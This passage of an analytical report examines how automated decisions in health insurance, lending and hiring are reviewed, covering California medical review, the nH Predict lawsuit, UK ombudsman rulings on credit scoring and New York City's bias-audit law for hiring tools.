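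The evaluation found several reviewers whose specialty did not seem to fit the case. A psychiatrist who specialised in elderly patients reviewed the case of a bulimic child under ten, a urologist reviewed a dispute over a jaw disorder, and a hand surgeon reviewed one about an adolescent's gender identity disorder. MAXIMUS, the company that supplied the reviewers, replied that all three had further qualifications. The urologist was also a certified oral surgeon, which answers the objection well. The psychiatrist was certified in general psychiatry and treated patients of all ages, but still seems a poor match for a child with an eating disorder. Kelch and Kuhns thought obvious mismatches were the exception.

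Missing reasons were a more common problem. Kelch and Kuhns read the online summaries of cases overseen by California's managed care department, which regulated most of the plans. In 12.2% of them, the reviewer cited no reason for the decision. In another 46%, the reviewer cited only common medical practice, with no supporting study or professional guideline. That is sometimes enough, as with chemotherapy, which is widely accepted as a cancer treatment. But about 30% of rulings on experimental treatment also relied on common practice alone, although the law required scientific evidence in those cases.

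The 12.2% figure probably makes the programme's later years look worse than they were. Rulings without reasons became much rarer from 2003, possibly just because the department's staff got better at copying reviewers' reasons into the summaries.

Kelch and Kuhns also found opposite rulings on similar requests. In 2009, reviewers approved Botox injections for a 51-year-old woman with chronic migraines, citing recent studies that suggested the injections worked. A year later, other reviewers refused Botox to a 38-year-old woman with severe migraines because trials had not shown a clear advantage over a placebo. The cases differed in that the second group also thought standard treatments might still help her. But much of the disagreement was over whether the evidence for Botox was good enough, and that judgment should not have depended on which reviewers a patient got.

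Panels reviewed both women's cases, but other patients who wanted Botox for migraines had a single reviewer and a looser standard of evidence. The difference generally depended on the insurer's reason for the denial. If the insurer called a treatment "experimental", the case went to three reviewers under a stricter test, while a treatment called "not medically necessary" went to one reviewer. The regulators could move a case to the other track, and Kelch and Kuhns recommended that they monitor this more closely.

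Disputes over bariatric surgery, which treats obesity by altering the stomach or intestine, are the best example of reviews influencing insurers' wider policies. Cases rose from 27 in 2001 to 91 in 2003, and reversals rose from 22 to 52. That year, the department called a meeting at which surgeons presented clinical studies to the insurers. Medical staff at health plans told Kelch and Kuhns that the surge in cases had made plans look more closely at the surgery.

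By 2005, the caseload had fallen to about 40 a year, and insurers came to approve the surgery routinely for patients who met medical guidelines. Reviews were not the only cause, since new research had appeared and the American College of Physicians published guidance in 2005. But the regulator's role seems important, because it noticed a pattern in individual rulings and brought together people who could change the policy. Reviewers still overturned about three-quarters of the remaining denials, so some patients who should have qualified apparently had to appeal.

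More recent evidence on the quality of California's rulings is mixed. Reviewers now overturn most of the denials they hear, but *A Critical Examination of Independent Medical Review Decision-making for Cardiovascular Procedures* (2023) found serious problems among 159 heart and blood vessel cases from 2015 to 2020. Reviewers overturned 52% of the denials, and fewer than a quarter of the reviews cited any evidence. Just over a third of the decisions conflicted with professional guidelines or published research, mainly because reviewers approved invasive procedures before patients had tried the recommended drugs or less invasive treatments.

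These were 159 cases in one field, so they can't establish how often California's reviewers are wrong overall. But they show that a reversal can be a mistake, and that reviewers still often failed to cite evidence years after the 2012 evaluation had criticised them for it.

### Workers' compensation

California's separate system of independent medical review for people injured at work produces very different results. Reviewers there reportedly uphold about nine in ten denials, and in Rischitelli's sample they upheld about 92%. MAXIMUS has supplied reviewers for both systems, so a general bias towards insurers at the company is unlikely to explain the gap.

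The rules are probably part of the explanation. California law presumes that the state's official treatment guidelines for injured workers are correct, and a doctor who wants to depart from them needs evidence strong enough to overcome that presumption. In health insurance, a reviewer has more freedom and can approve a treatment that is likely to help when others have not worked.

Coverage rules can greatly affect the outcome of Medicare drug appeals. *Trends in Formulary Coverage of Nonprotected Class Drugs Granted FDA Accelerated Approval* reports that patients lost 95 of 101 appeals over resmetirom, a liver drug, and 139 of 151 over an inhaled antibiotic. Common reasons were that Medicare did not accept the use or that the patient did not qualify for an exception. By contrast, Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center reports that reviewers approved 60% of appeals over cancer drugs prescribed for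 an approved use but refused by plans because of the preapproval process.

Professional guidelines may also make reversals less likely in ordinary health insurance. *Leaving No Stone Unturned*, published in AUANews, reports that in New York appeals over urological treatment, the odds of reversal were about 70% lower in cases that referenced the American Urological Association. Reviewers may use guidelines mainly to uphold denials, or the guidelines may support the insurers' decisions in those cases.

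In both systems, reviewers work from documents and do not examine the patient, so a good request can fail because the doctor left something out. In one California health insurance case from 2011, a woman lost her appeal for more Botox because her doctor had not recorded whether the first injections had helped. Health insurance patients usually have an internal appeal before outside review, which gives their doctors a chance to supply what is missing. An injured worker can go straight to outside review after the insurer's first refusal, with a weaker file.

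Easy access also changes the mix of cases. Workers pay nothing for a review and receive the application form with the denial, and the system produces well over 100,000 rulings in a typical year. Suppose reviewers in both systems overturn 60% of denials in strong cases and 5% in weak ones. If three-quarters of health insurance cases are strong but only a tenth of workers' compensation cases are, reviewers will overturn 46% of denials in health insurance and 10.5% in workers' compensation. The same reviewers could therefore produce both rates without being harsher on injured workers.

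These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the gap comes from guidelines, poor records or weak cases. An overturn rate, whether low or high, does not prove that denials were accurate or careless. For example, reviewers who faithfully follow an outdated guideline will uphold denials that are wrong.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

About three years after Gene Lokken's estate sued UnitedHealth, no court has decided whether the company used nH Predict to end patients' care improperly. In February 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plaintiffs rely largely on UnitedHealth's promise in plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs may therefore be able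 to win by showing that UnitedHealth broke this promise, without proving that nH Predict's forecasts were inaccurate.

Much of the dispute since then has been over documents. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether it had used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide the named plaintiffs' cases, and to allow broader discovery only if the plaintiffs got past that stage. The judge refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The ruling helped the plaintiffs, because a few patients' files might show little about how staff used the program across thousands of cases.

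In March 2026, after hearing arguments on the plaintiffs' motion to compel discovery, the court granted their requests, wholly or partly, in six of seven categories, Becker's Payer Issues reports. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum maintains that the tool does not make coverage determinations.

In the latest dispute, which is over damages, UnitedHealth asked in August to add a filed-rate defence to its answer to the lawsuit (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). This defence generally stops customers from claiming damages that would amount to challenging a price already filed with a regulator. One of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is the extra amount they say members paid for plans that did not deliver what they promised. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that the company had known about this theory of damages for months and should have acted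 sooner. If the defence succeeds, it could reduce what UnitedHealth has to pay without settling whether the denials were wrong.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

The 90% error rate that many news reports and social media posts attribute to nH Predict is the share of appeals that the plaintiffs say patients won. By their account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, and every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the known mistakes amount to 0.18% of denials, and the true share could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

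Federal investigators have found similarly high reversal rates. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage plans reversed about 95% of the nursing home denials that patients appealed, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. Most of these reversals were insurers changing their own decisions, but the rates still suggest a problem with the original process, even if it was only that insurers decided before they had the right documents.

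Patients had much less success in a study of one nursing home. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* reports that 47 of 453 short-term patients appealed against being discharged, and only 11 of the 47 (23.4%) won every appeal they brought. These patients were contesting the end of a stay, as Lokken's family might have, rather than an initial refusal to pay for one. But 20 of the 47 had traditional Medicare and no private insurer, and a single nursing home can't represent the country. The result is a good reason not to apply the 90% figure to every kind of rehabilitation dispute, though it can't show the right figure for nH Predict.

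### The insurers' case

Insurers argue that they need to review requests to limit wasteful spending, and that software makes this faster and more consistent. A program can approve a simple request in seconds and apply the same criteria to every patient. In June 2025, insurers in the trade group AHIP pledged that by 2027 they would answer at least 80% of electronic requests in real time if the paperwork was complete. Faster approvals would help many patients, since insurers approve most requests. In 2025 they denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in marketplace plans, according to KFF figures in MedCity News' *KFF* (2026).

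They can also point out that many initial denials are overturned. *Variation in medical claim denials* found that Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 20% of claims for inpatient care but reversed 58.5% of those denials, which left a final rate of 8.3%. But hospitals had already provided the care, and someone had to work to get each denial reversed.

Insurers have a better argument from the history of medicine. In the early 1990s, breast cancer patients demanded high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant, which cost up to $100,000. Insurers who refused lost expensive lawsuits, and some state legislatures required them to pay. Kelch and Kuhns report that by 2001, research on the treatment looked disappointing. An outside reviewer who approved it in 1993 might not have helped the patient. But insurers also resisted paying for new HIV drugs that later proved effective.

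Insurers say reversals happen because the reviewer often sees evidence the insurer did not have. This is plausible. Bruch raised the same possibility about the New York results, and NAIC notes that incorrect or missing patient details can delay approval or cause unexplained denials. Better paperwork can presumably win some appeals, since in the Vanderbilt study of Medicare drug appeals, 72% of the unsuccessful appeals over unapproved uses of cancer drugs failed for clerical reasons, such as a missing document or citation.

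But the same study found that in 88% of the successful appeals over such uses, an approved reference work or published research already supported the use. The insurer may not have known everything about the patient, but it could have checked those sources without an appeal.

IROs could distinguish between the two explanations fairly easily. They already forward patients' new evidence to the insurer, so they know when a file has changed. For each reversal, they could record whether the decisive document was in the file when the insurer last decided. Reversals based on the same file would be much better evidence of poor judgement. Those based on new documents would show where insurers should have asked for more information before refusing, which software could do cheaply.

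### Monitoring clinical AI

In medicine, professional bodies mostly monitor the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, rather than hear disputes about it. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional association for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI. Hospitals and imaging centres send it the output of their AI tools and information from radiologists' reports, such as whether the radiologist also found a brain bleed. The registry compares the two, so each site can track a tool's performance over time and compare it with other sites. A hospital that bought a new scanner could then notice if a tool had become less accurate.

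In 2024 the ACR also began recognising sites that manage AI well, under a programme called ARCH-AI. A site needs a group responsible for AI, a list of the tools it uses, and procedures for choosing, testing and monitoring them. Recognition is voluntary, and losing it would not stop a site from using AI.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health care organisations and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, protect their data, check tools for bias, train staff and keep monitoring performance. It also encourages confidential reporting of safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, but the Joint Commission could give it much more force by making it a condition of accreditation.

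None of these arrangements lets a patient dispute an individual result. If an AI tool misreads a woman's scan, she can complain to the hospital or the medical board, or sue, but the ACR's registry won't re-examine the scan.

There appear to be no published results showing that sites in these programmes diagnose patients more accurately or harm fewer of them. The registry could also make a tool look better than it is, because radiologists may have seen the tool's answer before writing their reports. Suppose a tool misses 10 of 100 fractures, and the radiologist catches six of those but accepts the tool's mistake on the other four. The reports will list 96 fractures, of which the tool missed six, so its miss rate will appear to be about 6% instead of 10%. A second radiologist who read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output would find some of the four missed fractures.

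## The record in finance

A doctor on an external review re-examines an individual patient's case, knows the subject and can lose their licence for bad work. Nobody in finance combines all three of these features. In the UK, ombudsmen review individual complaints about lenders. Banks employ model validators to test their scoring systems, and insurers rely on actuaries, who answer to their profession for the work they sign. Of these reviewers, a customer with a complaint can normally reach only the ombudsman.

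| Role | What they examine | Who employs them | What they can do | Who can discipline them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial ombudsman | One complaint | A body set up by Parliament | Order the firm to pay or act, if the consumer accepts | Their employer |
| Model validator | A whole model | Usually the bank | Recommend repairs or limits on use | Their employer |
| Actuary | Prices or reserves for many policies | An insurer or consultancy | Refuse to sign | Their professional association |

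### A refused loan, step by step

In November 2024, a borrower known as Mr O asked NatWest to add £45,000 to his mortgage of about £240,000, mostly to pay off credit cards and another loan. He failed the bank's credit scoring. NatWest said it could not take his application further and suggested he reapply in three to six months. He borrowed the money elsewhere and estimated that doing so cost him more than £13,000 extra.

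He first had to complain to NatWest. A firm usually has eight weeks to give its final answer, and the customer then has six months to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. NatWest accepted that nothing in his credit file was alarming, but said it also considered other factors and couldn't tell him why he had failed.

An investigator at the service then reviewed the complaint and sided with the bank. Many complaints end there, but either side can ask an ombudsman to decide, and Mr O did. The ombudsman sent both sides a provisional decision, considered his reply and then issued her final decision, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5826587* (2025). A final decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it. A consumer who rejects it can still go to court, but the firm can challenge it only through judicial review.

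By statute, ombudsmen decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Fairness over formulas* (2024), the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2024 that they can weigh non-legal standards, such as best practice, alongside the law. This gives them more freedom than a reviewer who only checks whether a lender followed its own rules.

Mr O's ombudsman used that freedom to criticise NatWest for being unable to tell the service why its system had rejected him. She also criticised it for not offering a manual review, although data protection guidance suggested he had a right to one. She didn't expect NatWest to give Mr O the details of its scoring, but she did expect it to explain its reasons to the service.

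She still thought an underwriter would probably have refused the loan, because his credit card debt had more than doubled since his 2022 application. She ordered NatWest to pay £500 for distress and inconvenience and turned down his request for £5,000 towards his costs.

The £500 compensated Mr O for the lack of a manual review but did not give him one. The ombudsman had to predict what an underwriter would have decided without knowing why the system had rejected Mr O, though she may well have been right. By then he had borrowed elsewhere, so a late approval might have been of little use.

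A borrower who has paid too much interest is in a better position than an applicant who was refused a loan, because an ombudsman can order a refund without making the bank take on a new risk.

### Whether ombudsmen see the model

Ombudsmen can legally require a firm to produce the documents needed to decide a complaint, which could presumably include the documentation for a scoring model. In the published decisions described here, ombudsmen asked for the reason behind a result or checked whether the lender had followed its criteria, but none of the decisions mentions an ombudsman testing a model.

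The lender Novuna told an ombudsman in confidence why it had refused a customer. McMahon (2024), in *DRN-4919993*, found the reason "objectively justifiable" but couldn't share it with the customer. Confidential review works well for a reason such as a missed payment, which an ombudsman can judge without statistics. It works less well if the reason is that people with similar files tend to default, because one file can't show that.

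Some banks don't know why their own systems reject applicants. Bank of Scotland's system refused a man a credit card, which he got after asking for a manual review. The bank told him it did not know how the system had reached its decision. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5242765*, the ombudsman added £100 to the £40 the bank had offered, because the bank had told applicants it would give a reason. The ombudsman could not force the bank to reveal its lending criteria. The customer later learned more by requesting his personal data from the bank.

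Review can also be narrow. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5954784*, the ombudsman checked whether the Royal Bank of Scotland had applied its criteria correctly and fairly when it automatically rejected a loan application, but left the choice of criteria to the bank. In another decision by the service, *DRN-6199135*, a man suspected that Bank of Scotland had refused him a £29,000 car loan because of his age. The ombudsman found no evidence of this, though a single file would be unlikely to show age bias, and said that only a court could decide whether the bank had broken the law.

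Ombudsmen treat fraud-detection software much the same way. In October 2025, Kroo Bank's system flagged a customer's regular payment to his own account elsewhere, and the bank restricted his whole account for nearly 14 hours. He had to make eleven payments by hand. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6048841* records that the alert was wrong, but the ombudsman rejected the complaint because no security system is entirely reliable and banks can decide how much risk to take.

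That seems reasonable for one false alarm. If hundreds of customers had the same problem, the system might be at fault, but an ombudsman couldn't order the bank to change it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5878956*, the ombudsman explained that this power belongs to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers.

### Caseload and funding

The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,600 complaints in the year to March 2026, down from 305,700 the year before. It upheld 30% of complaints, down from 34%, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The service reports that it upheld 26% between April and June 2026, or 30% excluding complaints about car finance commission.

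We can't compare these rates directly with overturn rates in medicine. The service counts a complaint as upheld if the outcome changes in the customer's favour, so Mr O's presumably counts even though he got no loan. The figures also cover many kinds of complaint, including those about scams and car insurance. Many lending complaints are about loans that firms approved. About 8,800 of the year's 22,800 credit card complaints alleged that the lender had given someone credit they couldn't afford.

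In its response to an FCA review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) said it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. Yet in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 86% of 196 responding firms said they used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the systems work well, because customers often can't tell when a firm has used AI, and a complaint like Mr O's could easily appear in the figures as a mortgage complaint.

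Customers are using AI to argue their cases. From a small sample, the service estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. It finds that AI can help people organise their complaints, but that some submissions cite laws and past decisions that don't exist. Some professional representatives have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages. When AI saves complainants work, it can therefore create more for reviewers.

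Firms pay for the service through a levy and case fees. Their first three cases each year are free, and each one after that costs £650, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). Since April 2025, professional representatives, such as claims companies, have also paid £250 for each case after their first ten.

The service gets its authority from Parliament, not from a profession. Its ombudsmen provide the outside appeal that Pasquale's proposals and BCS's register lacked, but they do not need a credential in lending or statistics, and no professional body can strike them off for poor decisions.

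### Limits on the ombudsman's discretion

The UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) proposes that ombudsmen follow the FCA's rules more closely. An ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly on any point where it had met its obligations under relevant FCA rules. If a rule was ambiguous, the service would have to ask the FCA what it meant. Most complaints would face a ten-year time limit, and the government would appoint the service's chair.

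A bill to make these changes reached the House of Commons in September and had not become law by late November (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). UK Finance, the trade association for banks, supports a closer link to the rules because it expects more consistent decisions (*Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service*, 2025). Which?, Citizens Advice and other groups worry that ombudsmen would start by presuming the firm was right (LBC, *‘Essential lifeline’ for consumers must not be restricted, say organisations*). The Treasury says the service will remain independent and impartial.

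The bill might change little for people refused loans by software. The FCA's lending rules mainly stop firms from approving loans that people can't afford. Where no FCA rule applied, ombudsmen would keep their discretion and could still criticise a bank that couldn't explain a score. The service has asked the FCA to set clear expectations that firms will explain how AI contributed to an outcome. If the FCA turned that into a rule, ombudsmen would have a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

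Since October 1, 2026, the service has also been able to dismiss complaints that involve no financial loss and no material distress or inconvenience, according to Mondaq's *Daily FSR Update* (2026). It might dismiss a complaint about a payment delayed for a day, but probably not Mr O's, because the ombudsman valued his distress at £500.

### Model validators

Banks examine scoring models, but mostly to protect themselves. In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance that called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. To do this, reviewers need the right incentives, enough expertise and enough influence within the bank.

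The regulators replaced the guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and describes three parts of validation. Validators check whether the design and assumptions make sense, compare predictions with outcomes, and monitor whether the model still works as customers and markets change. Under the guidance, a bank should still test the performance of a purchased model if the vendor won't share its code.

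The new guidance is looser in several ways. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI and AI agents. Regulators will not criticize banks merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

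A validator who works for the bank usually has much better access to the model than an outsider would, but the bank wants to use the model. Rejecting a profitable model could make a validator unpopular with managers who influence their pay and promotion, even if the validator reports to a different department from the people who built it. The regulators acknowledge that conflicts of interest can arise between the groups that develop and validate models.

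Their definition of model risk also focuses on the bank's finances. Refusing a good borrower costs the bank some profit, but this loss doesn't appear in the accounts as a default does, because the bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. Validators can therefore confirm that a model predicts well for accepted borrowers without finding out whether it refuses too many good applicants.

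A bank could test this by lending to a small random sample of people whom the model would narrowly reject. Suppose the model predicts that 15% of them will default. If the bank lends £1,000 each to 200 people, it should expect 30 defaults. If only 12 default, the model almost certainly overestimates this group's risk. If 30 default and repay nothing, the bank would lose £30,000, less the interest from the other borrowers.

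### Whether validation finds faults

Banks rarely publish their validators' reports, so there don't seem to be good figures on how many faults validators find. Outside inspections suggest that validators miss many faults or struggle to get them fixed. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of models that 65 banks already had to validate internally, and found more than 5,000 deficiencies. However, some of the deficiencies may have been minor, and the models were used to calculate how much capital banks needed, not to decide whether to approve particular loans.

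Incentives may explain some of the missed faults. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks that were allowed to use their own models to set capital requirements. A lower estimate of risk let a bank hold less capital, and the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks charged higher interest on loans assessed with these models, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models predicted.

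Faults in software that makes decisions about individuals can also last for years. In 2018, Wells Fargo disclosed that a tool it used to assess struggling homeowners had miscalculated attorneys' fees. As a result, the bank had wrongly denied or failed to offer mortgage modifications to about 870 customers, about 545 of whom lost their homes. Some cases dated from 2010. An appeal reviewer who checked the fees in one file might have found the mistake.

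The 2026 guidance might not cover a fault like this, because its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and software that applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank should have other controls for such software, but the exclusion is a good reason not to assume that validation covers every automated decision.

### Actuaries who sign

Actuaries bear more personal responsibility than most validators. American insurers need an actuary's signed opinion on whether they have set aside enough money for claims, and regulators often require one for proposed prices, especially in health insurance. An actuary who refuses to sign can delay a product, at least until the insurer finds another who will.

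Professional standards govern what actuaries can sign. The US standard on modelling requires them to understand a model's purpose and limitations, and to disclose when they rely on someone else's model without fully understanding it. The 2005 standard on risk classification, which covers how insurers sort people into groups, requires actuaries to show that a characteristic is related to expected costs, but not that it causes them. An actuary could therefore follow the standard and still approve a factor that disadvantages one ethnic group.

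The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary 2025* (2026) suggests that pressure to sign is a problem. Actuaries asked the board for confidential guidance 114 times in 2025. Some said managers were pressing them to sign defective price filings or a filing for a product that might be unlawful. Others asked about using Copilot and other AI tools in calculations, or about signing an opinion when someone else had done most of the work. A doctor who signs an insurer's denials may face similar questions, though a denial affects one patient and a price filing can affect thousands of customers.

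The board rarely recommends discipline. In 2025 it closed nine complaint cases and recommended discipline in two. Since 1992 it has closed 716 and recommended discipline in 61, or about 8.5%, with public discipline in 54 and a private reprimand in seven. That is fewer than two recommendations a year, while the American Academy of Actuaries has roughly 20,000 members.

Serious misconduct may be rare, but customers are also unlikely to complain. A driver who thinks her premium is unfair probably doesn't know which actuary signed the filing, let alone which assumption raised her price. None of the board's examples of alleged violations in 2025 mentions discriminatory pricing.

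### Colorado's insurance law

A 2021 Colorado law deals more directly with discrimination by insurers' algorithms. It covers outside data about customers, such as credit or purchasing records, and the models that use it. Insurers can't use either in a way that harms a protected group, such as people of one race, more than differences in insurance costs can reasonably explain. For example, if a group's claims cost 5% more on average but an algorithm raised the group's prices by 12%, the insurer would have to justify the other 7 percentage points.

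The state's insurance division wrote the first detailed rules for life insurers, which took effect in November 2023, and extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must list the models and outside data they use, test for unfair discrimination, and assign responsibility for fixing problems. They must also report regularly to the division, with either a company officer's signature confirming compliance or a plan to correct what is wrong. The officer doesn't have to be an actuary.

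In 2023 the division also drafted a more demanding test for life insurers. Insurers would have had to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices between groups. The division does not appear to have adopted the test. Without a common test, insurers' reports will be harder to compare.

The rules also require insurers to have a process for answering complaints about the data and models, and to give people enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. But the insurer runs that process, and the law doesn't give a person with an unexpectedly high premium an outside reviewer, so the law mainly strengthens system audits.

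### What an American borrower can get reviewed

An American refused credit can get reasons and corrections under the credit notice laws, but otherwise depends mostly on the lender's goodwill. Many credit card companies will reconsider an application if the applicant asks. If the applicant sues for discrimination, a court can order the lender to produce evidence about its model.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to lenders for a response, but it doesn't rule on them as an ombudsman would. A loan applicant with a correct credit report and no evidence of discrimination has nowhere to take a complaint that a model underestimates the creditworthiness of people like them.

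Complaints occasionally lead to a review of the whole system. In 2019, several couples said that Apple Card, a credit card from Goldman Sachs, had given the wife a much lower limit than her husband. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The complaints had spread widely on social media, so most applicants could not expect a similar response.

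### Lenders' objections

Lenders worry that revealing too much about their systems will help fraudsters avoid detection. This is a strong argument against publishing what triggers a fraud alert. When NatWest blocked a man's payment for two CDs, the ombudsman in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5630628* accepted this concern as a reason for not telling him exactly why. It is a much weaker argument against telling a reviewer in confidence, as Novuna did.

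In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276717*, the ombudsman agreed that revealing lending criteria could harm the lender DivideBuy commercially. A lender might trust a professional reviewer with such criteria, because the reviewer would lose a credential for leaking them. But the borrower would have to trust a reason they couldn't see. The reviewer could at least tell them whether they were refused because of a wrong figure, a missing record, or correct data that led the lender to consider them too risky.

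Giving customers more information doesn't always help them. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* describes research in which people who learned more about how a credit algorithm worked felt more confident about disagreeing with its decisions, but the extra information could make them worse at challenging errors. Lenders should therefore test explanations on customers before assuming longer ones are better.

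Cost is probably the best objection to ombudsman review of small loans. A lender that has used its three free cases pays £650 for each complaint even if it wins, so settling a weak complaint about £100 could be cheaper. The ombudsman service plans to consult on varying its fees, according to Mondaq's *Modernising The Redress System* (2026). Lower fees for simple cases could help.

Most disputes wouldn't need an ombudsman if lenders first offered a decent manual review, as Bank of Scotland did. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 small loans a year and 2% of the refused applicants ask for a manual review. The 2,000 reviews would cost the lender £30,000 at £15 each, while sending all those cases to the ombudsman at £650 each would cost £1.3 million. An outside reviewer could then take the cases that the manual review didn't settle and a random sample of those it did.

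## The record in hiring

An employer with one vacancy and 500 applicants has to reject 499 people, many of whom could do the job. None of them is entitled to it, and two sensible recruiters might rank them differently. A reviewer who would have chosen someone else therefore hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

Some rejections are clearly right or wrong. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance that the UK regulator is revising, gives the example of software that removes graduates who don't meet a job's minimum criteria. If 20,000 people apply and the software is 99.9% accurate, the ICO expects it to remove about 20 suitable candidates. An appeal could work well in these cases because candidates can prove they have the required degree, whereas someone the software ranked 300th for adaptability has no comparable fact to prove.

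Lawmakers have mostly regulated hiring software through audits that check the system for discrimination but leave employers free to choose whom to hire. New York City was the first to require such audits of commercial hiring tools.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer first decides whether the law applies to its tool. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or other simple output that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, the output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions reached in other ways.

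The employment law firm Fisher Phillips says in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law* that the law doesn't apply if employers make sure that managers play the predominant role in the decision. Two employers could therefore buy the same program and only one would need an audit.

If the law does apply, the employer needs an independent audit no more than a year old. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

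The employer must then publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Breaking these rules can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A bad audit result carries no penalty, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city doesn't require employers to act on it.

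### What the impact ratio leaves out

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups advance. If 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, the women's ratio is:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

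The ratio doesn't show whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 but be useless. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found that some used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Random scores will tend to make a tool look fair regardless of how it treats real applicants.

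The law also requires ratios only for sex and for race or ethnicity, so an audit could meet every requirement and still miss the kind of age discrimination that the EEOC found at iTutorGroup.

Auditors can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each screen 100 women and 100 men. Nine advance half of each group, while the tenth advances 50 men but only 20 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4 at the tenth employer but 0.94 in the combined data, and all ten could publish the combined ratio.

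Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which makes the results even less certain. Suppose another 50 applicants in the first example didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. If all 50 were women who advanced, women would have done slightly better than men.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked this information. About 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed that those applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

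Even without these adjustments, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and small groups can produce low ones by chance, so this doesn't mean that half of the tools were discriminatory. But it makes it hard to treat a published audit as a certificate of fairness, as some vendors have done.

### Auditors and their clients

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The interviewees disagreed about what made an auditor independent. Some thought auditors could advise clients on fixing their tools, while others thought this would compromise the audit. Many auditors worked for companies they already had relationships with. Some employers had used their own staff as auditors because they considered another department independent enough.

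Getting data was often harder than calculating the ratios. The law puts duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the data and may not want to share it. One client had no data on applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split between men and women because the US population is roughly evenly split. An auditor said it would be easy to choose rows of data that gave "stellar results", though this auditor and others said they would never do so.

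These accounts come from people who agreed to be interviewed, so they can't show how common such practices are. The interviewees also had some stake in clearer rules, which could bring auditors more work. But many criticised a law that had created part of their market, which makes their criticism more credible.

### Why a missing audit proves little

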